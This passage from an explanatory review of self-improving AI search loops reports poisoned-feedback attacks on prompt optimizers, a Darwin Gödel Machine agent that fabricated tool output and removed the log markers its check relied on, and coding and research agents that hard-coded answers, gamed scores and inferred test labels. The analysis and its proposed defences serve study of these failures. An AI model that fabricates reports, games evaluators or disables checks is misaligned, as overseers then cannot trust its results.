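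Later projects have set different limits. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness for comparison and withheld the evaluation examples and reference answers during the search. In *MoMHa* (2026), a similar loop that also scores safety, the proposer can open the search examples but gets a redacted history of earlier runs.

Instructions may be a weak substitute for such limits. Lee and colleagues give the proposer written instructions on what it must not do. From reading the logs, they suspect that after enough rounds the accumulated traces influence the proposer more than the instructions do. They did not measure this, but if they are right, a false entry in the logs could outweigh a correct instruction.

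### Wrong tests

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of false feedback. They used 184 programming problems, each with four public tests and a larger set of hidden ones. They swapped the expected answers of two public tests, which made both tests wrong. A model wrote a program and revised it up to eight times, each time after seeing one public test that the program failed. The hidden tests stayed correct and determined whether a program was right.

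The setup is harsh because once the model writes a correct program, the only failures it sees come from the two swapped tests and are false. Half of the public tests were wrong, although Chen and colleagues say the design simulates a few wrong tests among mostly correct ones.

All six models became less accurate. GPT-5 began with 82.4% of its programs correct, fell to 71.4% after one revision and finished at 78.1%. Its accuracy fell and then recovered somewhat because it often broke a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then repaired the program when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2% over the eight revisions, although its accuracy had improved as it revised with the original tests. The other four, all small open models, lost between 4 and 6 points. Two of them had been trained with COBALT, the researchers' method for teaching models to revise code. Newer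 models may resist wrong tests better.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a model changed its code to fit a wrong test. They counted a revision if the model had just seen a wrong test that its previous program failed, and the new program passed that test and all the correct public tests. They found 879 such revisions in 294 of GPT-5's runs, and 698 in 297 of Claude's. Each model had 2,944 runs, 16 per problem, so about one run in ten contained at least one such revision.

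This count understates the damage. Claude had about 520 fewer correct programs at the end than at the start. Even if all 297 runs with a counted revision ended with a wrong program, more than 200 other runs went from right to wrong without a counted revision. A model can break its program while trying to satisfy a wrong test and still fail that test.

In most models, the most common change made the program solve a different problem. One task concerns a shopper who can steal items while the cashier is busy scanning others. If scanning takes no time, he has to pay for everything. A wrong test gave his bill as zero, so the model deleted its check for this case and let him skip the checkout. Most models wrote the wrong answer directly into the code less often, but the COBALT-trained version of Qwen3 8B did so in 435 of its 855 counted revisions.

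Lee and colleagues point out that overfitted code is easier to inspect than overfitted weights, because a reader can see hard-coded answers. This argument for searching over code is weaker if reviewers look only at the changed lines. Chen and colleagues warn that such reviewers may miss a program that has started to solve the wrong problem.

A search loop with an archive has some protection that this experiment lacked, because it can keep the original correct program. That protection fails if the wrong tests also determine the score, because the acceptance rule will then favor the damaged program.

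Training can make models more or less likely to follow wrong tests. Fine-tuning and standard COBALT training raised the number of counted revisions by Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the number fell to 85, and the model's accuracy rose over the eight revisions instead of falling. Its score on a separate coding benchmark dropped slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%, perhaps because the model had become less likely to follow correct feedback. The researchers created the wrong tests for training and evaluation in the same way, so the training may not help with other kinds of error.

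### Poisoned feedback

An optimiser will pursue a harmful goal if the score rewards it. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by rewarding GEPA for lowering a model's accuracy while keeping the task instructions intact. GEPA added irrelevant trivia to the prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how an outsider could cause this kind of damage. Their attacker controls some of the requests that the optimiser learns from and, in some cases, the score, but cannot change the model's weights or the optimiser's code. An attacker could gain this control if a company improves its prompts using customer requests that its staff cannot read for privacy reasons, or buys its scores from an outside service that someone has hacked.

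Most of the experiments used TextGrad, an optimizer that revises a prompt in response to written feedback, with GPT-4.1 as both the optimizer and the model under test. The starting prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant. At each of 50 steps, Zhao and colleagues measured how often the model complied with 300 harmful requests the optimizer had not seen. They recorded the highest of the 50 rates, since a company might stop optimizing at any step.

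| What the attacker does | Intended score | Compliance at the start | Highest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends harmful requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Sends harmful requests | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Replaces the score with a measure of harm | Helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Adds fake feedback to harmful requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Adds fake feedback to harmful requests | Correctness | 8% | 56% |
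| Adds fake feedback, with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless set | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% |
| Adds fake feedback, but the optimizer marks where each request begins and ends | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone did not make the model less safe when the score measured helpfulness. The optimizer responded to them by writing a prompt that put safety first. The same requests did make the model less safe when the score measured correctness, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score also rewards safe answers. A company's ordinary choice of score can therefore determine whether the attack works.

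Replacing the score did far more damage. The optimizer's instructions still told it to improve helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm, and it wrote prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. A second optimizer, Trace, gave a similar result.

The fake-reward attack does not require access to the score. The attacker adds text resembling the optimizer's own feedback to each request, giving high marks to requests likely to produce a harmful answer and low marks to the rest. The optimizer reads the requests and the real feedback together, so it can mistake the fake marks for real ones and treat harmful answers as successes. An attacker can learn which requests are likely to produce harmful answers by trying them on the public product.

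The attack still had some effect when 90% of the requests came from a mostly harmless set. But Zhao and colleagues did not test that mixture without the fake feedback, so it is unclear how much of the increase the attack caused. They also report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

Their defence puts markers around each request so the optimiser can tell which text came from a user. This cut the highest compliance rate from 30% to 15% without lowering the helpfulness score. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about the markers and imitates them.

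Optimisers that read full traces may be more exposed to this attack, because a trace can include web pages, files and tool results as well as user requests. Anyone who can write to one of these sources could add fake feedback. Zhao and colleagues did not test GEPA or Meta-Harness, so the size of the risk for those optimisers is unknown.

### Accidental errors and attacks

The swapped tests in the coding experiment represent honest mistakes, such as a badly written test. These errors are not coordinated, so other tests will often contradict them. An attacker can choose errors that all push the search in the same direction, and can change them when a defense appears. Chen and colleagues say their results do not establish security against attackers. Defenses that work against one problem may do little against the other.

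| Defense | Accidental errors | Deliberate poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Train the proposer on examples with wrong feedback | Greatly reduced the problem in one small model | Untested |
| Mark where outside text begins and ends | No help, because a wrong test is real feedback | Weakens fake feedback, but cannot correct a score that an attacker has replaced |
| Compare several independent scores | Can reveal errors that the scores do not share | Can reveal a replaced score if the attacker does not control the others (untested) |
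| Check who wrote each test and log entry | Little help when a trusted person makes a mistake | Can keep an outsider's text out of the feedback |
| Check the result against a trusted specification and separate tests | Can catch a program that has drifted from its task | Can catch the damage if the attacker cannot change the checks |

The final check also has to measure the property that the attack damages, so a company would need to test the final prompt for safety as well as helpfulness. During the fake-reward attack, the model's helpfulness score averaged 0.57, slightly above its starting value of 0.55. A company that tracked only helpfulness would have seen a small improvement while the model became four times as likely to comply with harmful requests.

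## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers used to check it

In the attacks on prompt optimizers, an outsider wrote the false feedback. An agent can also produce false records of its own work, and if the evaluator relies on those records, the agent can raise its score by changing how it keeps them. This happened in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system that searches for better coding agents. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Each candidate in the DGM is such a program, and agents write new candidates by editing their own code.

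*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on a set of programming tasks instead. The weights of the language models stay fixed.

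### How the agent edits itself

The search starts with one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. In each round the loop draws a parent from the archive. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

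$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favors agents with high scores, and the second favors agents with few children. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solved 20% and has none.

A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent, and the loop scores that agent on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks in separate runs. In SWE-bench, an agent has to resolve real reported issues in Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages.

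A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run met this standard. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that rejected lower-scoring agents would have discarded them.

In 2025, using models that are now old, the search produced an agent that solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks after 80 rounds, up from 20% for the starting agent. The agents had learned to view files by line, to replace short passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When the starting agent made all the edits, the search reached 39%, so having improved agents make the edits accounted for the smaller part of the gain. Without an archive, when each agent replaced the last, the search reached only 23%.

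The 30-point gain is too large to be explained by luck in picking the best agent, because Zhang and colleagues scored the leading agents on 200 tasks, where the standard error of a 50% score is about 3.5 points. Overfitting is harder to rule out, because o1's prompt included the private tests that SWE-bench uses to judge each solution. The agents never saw these tests while solving tasks, but o1 could have included hints about them in its proposals. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no stored answers. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, so at least part of the improvement was not specific to SWE-bench.

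### False reports of tool use

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its context was very long, sometimes wrote a command and its output as ordinary text instead of using its tools to run the command. In one log, the invented output showed six tests of the web framework Django all passing in a total of 0.001 seconds. Claude wrote that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the program they were checking.

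These reports can mislead the agent that wrote them. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests.

The researchers then ran a separate search, on SWE-bench tasks, for an agent that did not falsely report using tools. To tell real tool use from invented tool use, they had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever it called a tool. Checking functions searched the model's own text for the same markers, because a marker there meant that the model had imitated a log entry without calling the tool. This method misses false reports that don't include the markers, such as those in a different format.

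An agent could earn up to two points on each task. It earned the first if the checking functions found no false reports, and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that makes up tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. Using so few tasks reduces the compute needed for the search, but it can miss an occasional fault. If an agent made a false report on one task in ten, independently each time, it would have a 73% chance of making none on three tasks.

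### What happened at node 114

The search ran for 150 rounds. Zhang and colleagues number the agents as nodes in a family tree and discuss two in detail.

Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made false reports easier to detect, and then tried several remedies. One was to delete a false report from the model's output when the program found that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial solution and say that it did not cheat. Deleting a false report helps if it keeps the report out of the agent's later context. But it also removes the text that the checking functions search, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model makes fewer false reports or the program just deletes them.

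Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. In the second, the agent rewrote the part of its code that records tool calls. The old code wrote the tool's name, input and result under three separate markers. The new code put them in a single record with ordinary labels, and a similar edit removed the marker on the model's next response. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, and the checking functions found no false reports. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the agent still fabricated tool use.

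The missing markers explain the first point on each task but not the second. Zhang and colleagues do not say how the evaluator determined that an agent without markers had used tools in every call.

As precautions, the researchers hid the checking functions from the coding agent while it modified itself and instructed it not to change the markers. They do not say whether o1, which writes the proposals, could see the checking functions. The agent could see the code that wrote the markers, because that code was part of its own program. The instruction may also have drawn attention to the markers by implying that something depended on them.

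Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating, which they call objective hacking, happened more often when the agent could see the functions, so hiding them apparently helped. This is direct evidence on a question that Google's advice for AlphaEvolve leaves open, but the size of the effect is unknown because the paper gives no counts.

It is also unclear whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. It broke an instruction, but it described the edit in a comment as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which is how a programmer might describe routine tidying. The search would have given the agent the same score whatever its motive, so a loop can produce this kind of exploit even if no model in it intends to cheat.

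The paper documents only this one lineage. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", without saying how many. The example therefore proves that the exploit is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is, especially in newer models.

### Hidden evaluators and protected measurements

Node 114 shows the difference between hiding an evaluator and protecting a measurement. An evaluator is hidden if the proposer cannot read the scoring code. A measurement is protected if the candidate cannot alter the data that the scoring code uses. In the tool-use experiment, a candidate $x$ received the score

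$$y = E(L(x)),$$

where $L(x)$ is the log that the candidate's own program produced and $E$ is the hidden check. Hiding $E$ makes it harder to work out which logs will score well. But the candidate still controls $L$, and it can change the log in a way that raises the score without knowing anything about $E$.

Making the scoring code impossible to edit would not have helped either. That precaution matters when the agent can edit the file that contains the scoring code, but the agent at node 114 did not change the checking functions. They worked as written on a log that no longer contained the markers they were written to detect.

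The main SWE-bench experiment was better protected because the evaluator ran the benchmark's tests on the code the agent had written, so an agent could not raise its score by changing its log. The trusted process in the radio-network study also protected its measurements, but neither design helps if the score measures the wrong thing.

### Possible repairs

The most direct repair is to record tool use outside the agent's program. The software that runs the agent's commands can keep its own list of them, and a trusted program on the agent's connection to Claude could save each reply before the agent's code can alter it. An evaluator could then compare the claims of tool use in those replies with the commands that actually ran. Recognizing such claims in ordinary text is harder than searching for a marker, so this repair would also need a better detector.

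Other repairs are simpler but leave more gaps. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any of those in the table.

| Repair | Effect on the edit at node 114 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record tool calls outside the agent | The edit no longer affects the record of which tools ran | The evaluator must still recognize false claims in the model's text |
| Reject agents that change the logging code | Blocks the edit | Other code could alter the log after the agent writes it |
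| Give no points when the markers are missing | Removes the reward for the edit | An agent could write markers without calling a tool |
| Plant a known false report and see whether the check finds it | Can reveal that the check has stopped working | An agent could handle the planted report differently from real ones |

The third repair addresses the design's general mistake of treating the absence of detected false reports as proof of honesty. An agent with no markers in its log should have received a failed or invalid result, because the check could not work without them.

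Zhang and colleagues instead relied on the hidden functions, the instruction and human review. The archive keeps every change and its ancestry, so they could trace the perfect score to the edit that caused it. Sakana AI says this record made the problem easy to detect, and that preventing such attempts needs more work. This kind of review is practical for one suspicious winner whose last edit is short, but it would be much harder if the exploit had come early in a long lineage.

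Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who both worked on the DGM, later helped extend it in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Agents can now also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which was fixed in the DGM. In the main experiments, they still cannot change how the loop evaluates agents or chooses parents, and they never see the final test tasks. The paper acknowledges that withholding the test tasks does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search.

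These limits may reduce performance only slightly. In a side experiment, the researchers let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The resulting agents scored 0.491 on test tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the researchers' rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that agents choose parents better than a good fixed rule. *Hyperagents* still describes letting agents adapt their own evaluation as a promising direction. Such a system would need some other protected measurement to show whether a new evaluation was better or just easier to satisfy.

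Zhang and colleagues argue that self-improving loops could also make AI systems safer. An agent that can find better editing tools might also find better safeguards, or become easier to inspect, if the score included those properties. Node 96 offers some support, since its lineage did reduce false reports of tool use. But at node 114, the score already included a safety property, and the agent got full marks without having that property.

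The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also suggests giving the system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest. To catch node 114, that part would have needed its own record of which tools the agent used.

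## A tennis-prediction loop that changed its own scoring

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, but most people who run a search loop want an agent to improve something else, such as a script that trains a model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program for this purpose (Karpathy, 2026). Other people soon adapted it to their own tasks. In one adaptation, which predicted tennis matches, the coding agents ended up raising the score by writing corrections for small groups of test matches into the code.

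### Autoresearch

Three files matter in autoresearch. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the function that measures the result. `train.py` trains a small language model, and it is the only file the agent may edit. `program.md` holds the instructions that a person writes for the agent.

In each round the agent changes `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes and reads the validation loss. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old file. The fixed time limit makes the results comparable on one machine and allows about 100 experiments in a night.

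VentureBeat reports that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a larger model trained 11% faster when Karpathy applied those 20 changes to it. The time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. In the Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), Karpathy said that a second round had cut it to 1.65 hours. For that round, he had told the agent to take ideas from a related project, and it wrote some new architecture as well as adjusting settings.

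A GitHub user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually spoil the validation set, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Karpathy's progress chart includes an example of a lucky change. It shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, and the last improvement only changed the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed determines the random numbers used in training, so there is no reason to expect the same seed to help elsewhere, and in a later session it did not. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that Karpathy called such gains fragile and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

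The speedup on the larger model suggests that many of the 20 changes were real improvements, though that test may have used the same data.

The scoring is also vulnerable because the agent can edit `train.py`, which calls the measuring function and prints the result that decides whether a change is kept.

### The tennis loop

*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes a loop that Nick Oak modeled on autoresearch. This is one practitioner's account of a single run, but Oak published the code and kept the gamed versions on a separate branch, so others can check it.

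The program predicts who will win a tennis match. It gives each player an Elo rating, a measure from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses, and keeps separate ratings for hard, clay and grass courts. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, combines these ratings with about 200 other facts about the players and the match. The model was trained on 132,503 men's and 112,343 women's matches. The loop scored it on 607 men's and 335 women's matches, mostly or entirely from 2026. The loop used these scores to choose between candidates, so the matches served as a validation set, though Oak calls them a test set.

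Each round started a new worker, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4. The worker read the instructions, a research log of earlier successes and failures, and the current code. Oak had added the log because workers kept retrying ideas that had failed. Each worker could edit four files, which covered the settings, the Elo ratings, the input features and the models. A script then ran the tests, trained the models and computed the score. If the score beat the previous best, the loop kept the change. Otherwise, it restored the old code.

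The score was the average of the ROC-AUC for men's matches and the ROC-AUC for women's. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. Suppose the model estimates the chance that the first-listed player wins. If $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are its estimates for matches that this player won and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ its estimates for matches that this player lost, then

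$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[p_i > q_j],$$

with ties counting as half. This is the share of pairs in which the won match has the higher estimate. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the estimates matters.

### From tennis modeling to individual corrections

| Iterations | Main kind of change | Average gain per accepted change | Score at the end |
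|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Better settings and features | 0.0014 | 0.7609 |
| 16–21 | Specialist models for narrow conditions | 0.0016 | not stated |
| From 22 | Specialists for single tournaments | 0.0069 | 0.7910 |
| 30–33 | Shifts to predicted probabilities | 0.0153 | 0.8523 |

The loop's score began at 0.7454. The largest early gain, 0.0055, came from giving the men's and women's models separate settings. Other changes added information such as a player's form that season and the round of the tournament. These are sensible ideas for predicting tennis, and Oak considers the whole rise to 0.7609 genuine.

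Some of the 0.0155 gain could still be luck. If the first-listed player won about half of the matches, the standard error of the combined score is about 0.017 by a standard approximation, slightly more than the gain. The difference between two versions' scores is less noisy than this, because versions of the same program make many of the same mistakes. But the loop kept only the changes that happened to do well on these matches, which could have inflated the gain.

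After a few rounds with little progress, the workers turned to specialists. A specialist is a small model trained on one kind of match, such as last-16 matches on clay, and the program blends its predictions with the main model's. (Oak is inconsistent about when specialists first appeared. He credits them with part of the early gain, but a chart caption says there were none in the first 15 iterations.) Each new specialist looked reasonable on its own, and the average gain was close to that of the earlier changes, so there was no sign of a problem in the score.

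In iteration 22, a worker added specialists for individual tournaments, and the score rose by 0.0091. The number of specialists went from 7 to 18 in that iteration and reached 22 by iteration 24. For matches at Delray Beach, the program replaced the main model entirely with a specialist. Oak estimates that the validation set contained about five such matches.

The last four changes altered the predicted probabilities directly. After the model had produced a probability $p$, the program replaced it with $p'$, where

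$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + s.$$

The workers wrote the value of $s$ into the code for each tournament, or for one round of a tournament. For the four quarter-finals in Dubai, they set it to 3.75, which turns a 50% chance into 98%. By iteration 33, the code contained 122 of these shifts, about one for every eight matches in the validation set.

Adding the same shift to every match would leave ROC-AUC unchanged because the order would stay the same, but shifting only one small group moves it past other matches. Suppose the first-listed players won two men's matches, and the model had ranked each above half of the matches that first-listed players lost. Moving both to the top of the ranking would add about 0.0016 to the combined score, slightly more than the average early improvement.

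Oak does not say how the workers chose the values. They could run their own tests before submitting a candidate. Oak's rules blocked changes to the data but apparently did not stop workers from reading it, so each worker may have checked its ideas against the validation matches many times before the loop recorded a score.

### Overfitting and the editable evaluator

Oak concludes that the agents learned to rewrite the rules the loop used to measure success. His account describes two faults that need different fixes.

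One fault is that the rules allowed overfitting. They permitted a specialist for one tournament or a correction for one round, and both raised the score. The ROC-AUC correctly measured how the program ranked those 942 matches, but it was no longer a good guide to how the program would rank other matches. This did not require tampering with the evaluator.

The other fault is that the workers could edit `models.py`, which contained `evaluate_model()`, the function that computed the score. A worker could have rewritten that function to return 0.99 whatever the predictions were. The code that Oak prints does not show any worker doing this. The shifts are in `predict_proba()`, which returns the program's predictions, so the evaluator scored the altered predictions in the usual way.

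On that evidence, the shifts were a more blatant form of what the specialists were already doing. They also count as reward hacking, because a correction for four matches in Dubai raises the score without improving tennis prediction.

### The repairs

Oak moved the scoring code into a separate file, `evaluate.py`, and made the loop reject any round in which that file had changed. This stops the loop from accepting edits to `evaluate_model()`, and Oak writes that it solved the whole class of problem. It would not have blocked the shifts by itself, because they did not change the scoring code.

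The check on the file could also miss edits. The `git diff` command, as Oak prints it, lists only changes that have not been staged or committed, so a worker that could run git might pass the check by committing its edit. Comparing the file with a trusted copy would avoid this. Oak also recommends running the evaluator in an isolated process, as the radio-network study did.

A controlled experiment confirms that agents can overfit even when the evaluator is read-only. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write a program that finds verses of the Quran in speech-recognition transcripts of 258 recordings. Lower scores were better, and an empty program scored 2.0. Over three runs each, Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.0071, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.0783. Codex achieved its lower score largely by storing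 answers. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's contained none.

Oak's next repair checks the predicted probabilities. They must all lie between 0.01 and 0.99, their mean must lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and their standard deviation must exceed 0.05. These limits catch crude failures, such as a program that gives every match the same probability. They would have missed many of the shifts, since even the shift of 3.75 keeps a match below 0.99 if its original probability was below about 0.70. Because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, a program can also squeeze them all into the permitted range and keep the same score. Oak accepts that a clever agent could still get past these checks.

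Oak also proposes an alarm that pauses the loop when a gain is more than three times the recent average. With an average of 0.0014, the limit would be 0.0042, so the alarm would have paused the run at iteration 22, before most of the false improvement. It would have missed the narrower specialists in iterations 16 to 21, because their gains were ordinary in size. Oak expects the alarm to let real breakthroughs pass, but his largest real gain, 0.0055, would also have exceeded that limit. After a false alarm, a person only has to read one change. Approving a bad change does more harm, because it raises the average. After several gains of about 0.0069, the limit would be about 0.0207, and the jump of 0.0212 at iteration 30 would barely have set off the alarm.

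A separate holdout set is the best of these repairs against overfitting, because a correction for this year's quarter-finals in Dubai does not improve predictions for matches in other weeks. A holdout set as large as the validation set would be large enough to easily detect a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, which is about six standard errors, but too small to confirm a gain of 0.0155 with much confidence. New tennis matches take place every week, so a designer can keep collecting holdout data that no earlier round of the loop has used.

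*Weight Coding* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a loop in which agents edit the weights of a recommendation system. Data from one group of days guides the search. A second group is used only to discard edits whose effect reverses there. A third is kept out of the search and helps determine whether to try the result on real users. A flaw in the evaluator can still affect scores on the third group. In one diagnostic test, an edit that made items indistinguishable raised a score from 0.626 to 0.639 because the evaluator resolved ties in the candidate's favor. The evaluator now also counts ties against the candidate.

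In their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a holdout set, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told the agents how the data was split and isolated the runs from one another. The agents' programs no longer contained stored answers. On the held-out recordings, Codex had an average error of 0.085 and Claude 0.121, so Codex, which had memorized answers in the first study, wrote the program that generalized better in the second. The researchers made all four changes together, so the result does not show how much the holdout set contributed. Removing the answers from the reports may have mattered just as much, because it left the agents without that text to copy.

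After Oak's repairs, the score was 0.7449, which is below the 0.7609 that he considers honest and slightly below the starting score. He does not explain the drop. The early changes may have been partly overfitted, or he may have removed some of them along with the later ones. He also changed how the data was split at some point after the run, which could make the scores hard to compare.

About 200 further runs reached 0.7611, which Oak describes as a real improvement. His comments on Hacker News, posted as buildoak, make this less certain. He first calls 0.7611 the combined score, then says that he dropped the women's matches and that 0.7611 is the best score for men only. If it covers only men, it cannot be compared with 0.7449 or 0.7454. He gives that model's accuracy as 68.5%, which is lower than the men's model's 68.7% before the search began.

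### Whether the agents copied earlier changes

Each worker was a new session, so its only information about earlier rounds came from the log and the code. Oak suggests that the workers saw that their predecessors' increasingly doubtful changes had gone unchallenged and took this as permission to go further. He compares this to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

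This is a conjecture, and the acceptance rule alone could have produced the same sequence. Once the ordinary ideas ran out, overfitted changes were among the few that could still raise the score, so the rule kept them. Each one also made the next easier to write. A program that already selects matches by tournament name needs only a small addition to shift their probabilities, regardless of what the worker treats as acceptable.

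Separating these explanations would require giving new workers the same task and rules, with the doubtful changes visible to only some of them. Controlled tests of copying exist for other tasks, but Oak did not run one and invites others to try. His later runs cannot separate the explanations either, because he removed the doubtful code and tightened the checks at the same time.

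## Automated alignment researchers: when the score measures safety

The false gains in the tennis loop only made a program look better at predicting matches. Other loops search for ways to make AI models safer, for example by training a model to stop deceiving its users. If an agent in such a loop exploits the evaluator, the developers may believe they have a safer model when they do not.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce misleading safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, includes many tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that people judge badly. Errors on these tasks could go unnoticed and add up to a convincing but wrong conclusion. Two projects from Anthropic's fellowship program avoided such tasks by giving agents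 problems with a numerical score, which made progress easy to measure but which the agents could exploit.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The strong model should outperform its teacher by drawing on its own knowledge instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

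In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

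Here $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy on the test, $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $A_{\text{student}}$ is its accuracy after training with the method under test. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. To test a method, the agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked. They shared their findings and code, so each agent's context included the others' results. In development runs, the agents did best when they had a local copy of all the findings to browse, because they came across results they would not have known to search for.

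Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents had unlimited access to scores from the test set, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge was essentially a validation set.

Results on other data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The summary also reports that the most effective method gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. However, Wen and colleagues report that the method in that trial had a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 has apparently not been tested at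 that scale.

### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of reward hacking and say that they predicted none of them.

The first was to find shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, a model has to judge whether an answer is correct, and an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually the correct one. In the coding task, where several language models had written the solutions, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution test, which used problems that were harder or came from a different source, so the test would not have exposed them.

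In the second hack, agents wrote tests for the programs in the coding task and ran them to see which programs worked. This gives correct labels but bypasses both the teacher and the student, so it doesn't show how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Because of hacks like these, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search.

The third was to select random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. If seeds affect the measured score only by chance, selecting them this way raises the score without improving the method.

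The fourth was to infer test labels from changes in the score. An agent picked the five test items it was least sure about, tried both answers to each and kept whichever gave the higher PGR.

Anthropic writes that the researchers detected and disqualified hacked entries, and gives the most-common-answer shortcut and the code execution as examples. Neither Anthropic nor Wen and colleagues say whether seed selection or inferred labels contributed to the score of 0.97.

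Cheating was also hard to predict in other automated alignment runs in 2026. In one run, a language model judged the work, and its scores were so noisy that the agents kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. They went back to resubmitting after the researchers told them to try something new. In another run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and produced a useful result. Repeats of both runs went much the same way, so a trial run may be a better guide to how agents will behave than the designers' expectations.

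### Inferring test labels from an exact score

The fourth hack works on any two-class test that returns an exact score. Suppose the test has $n$ items. The agent submits a full set of answers and notes the accuracy $A$, which it can follow through the PGR because the other two quantities in the formula are fixed. It then changes only its answer to item $i$ and submits again. The new accuracy is

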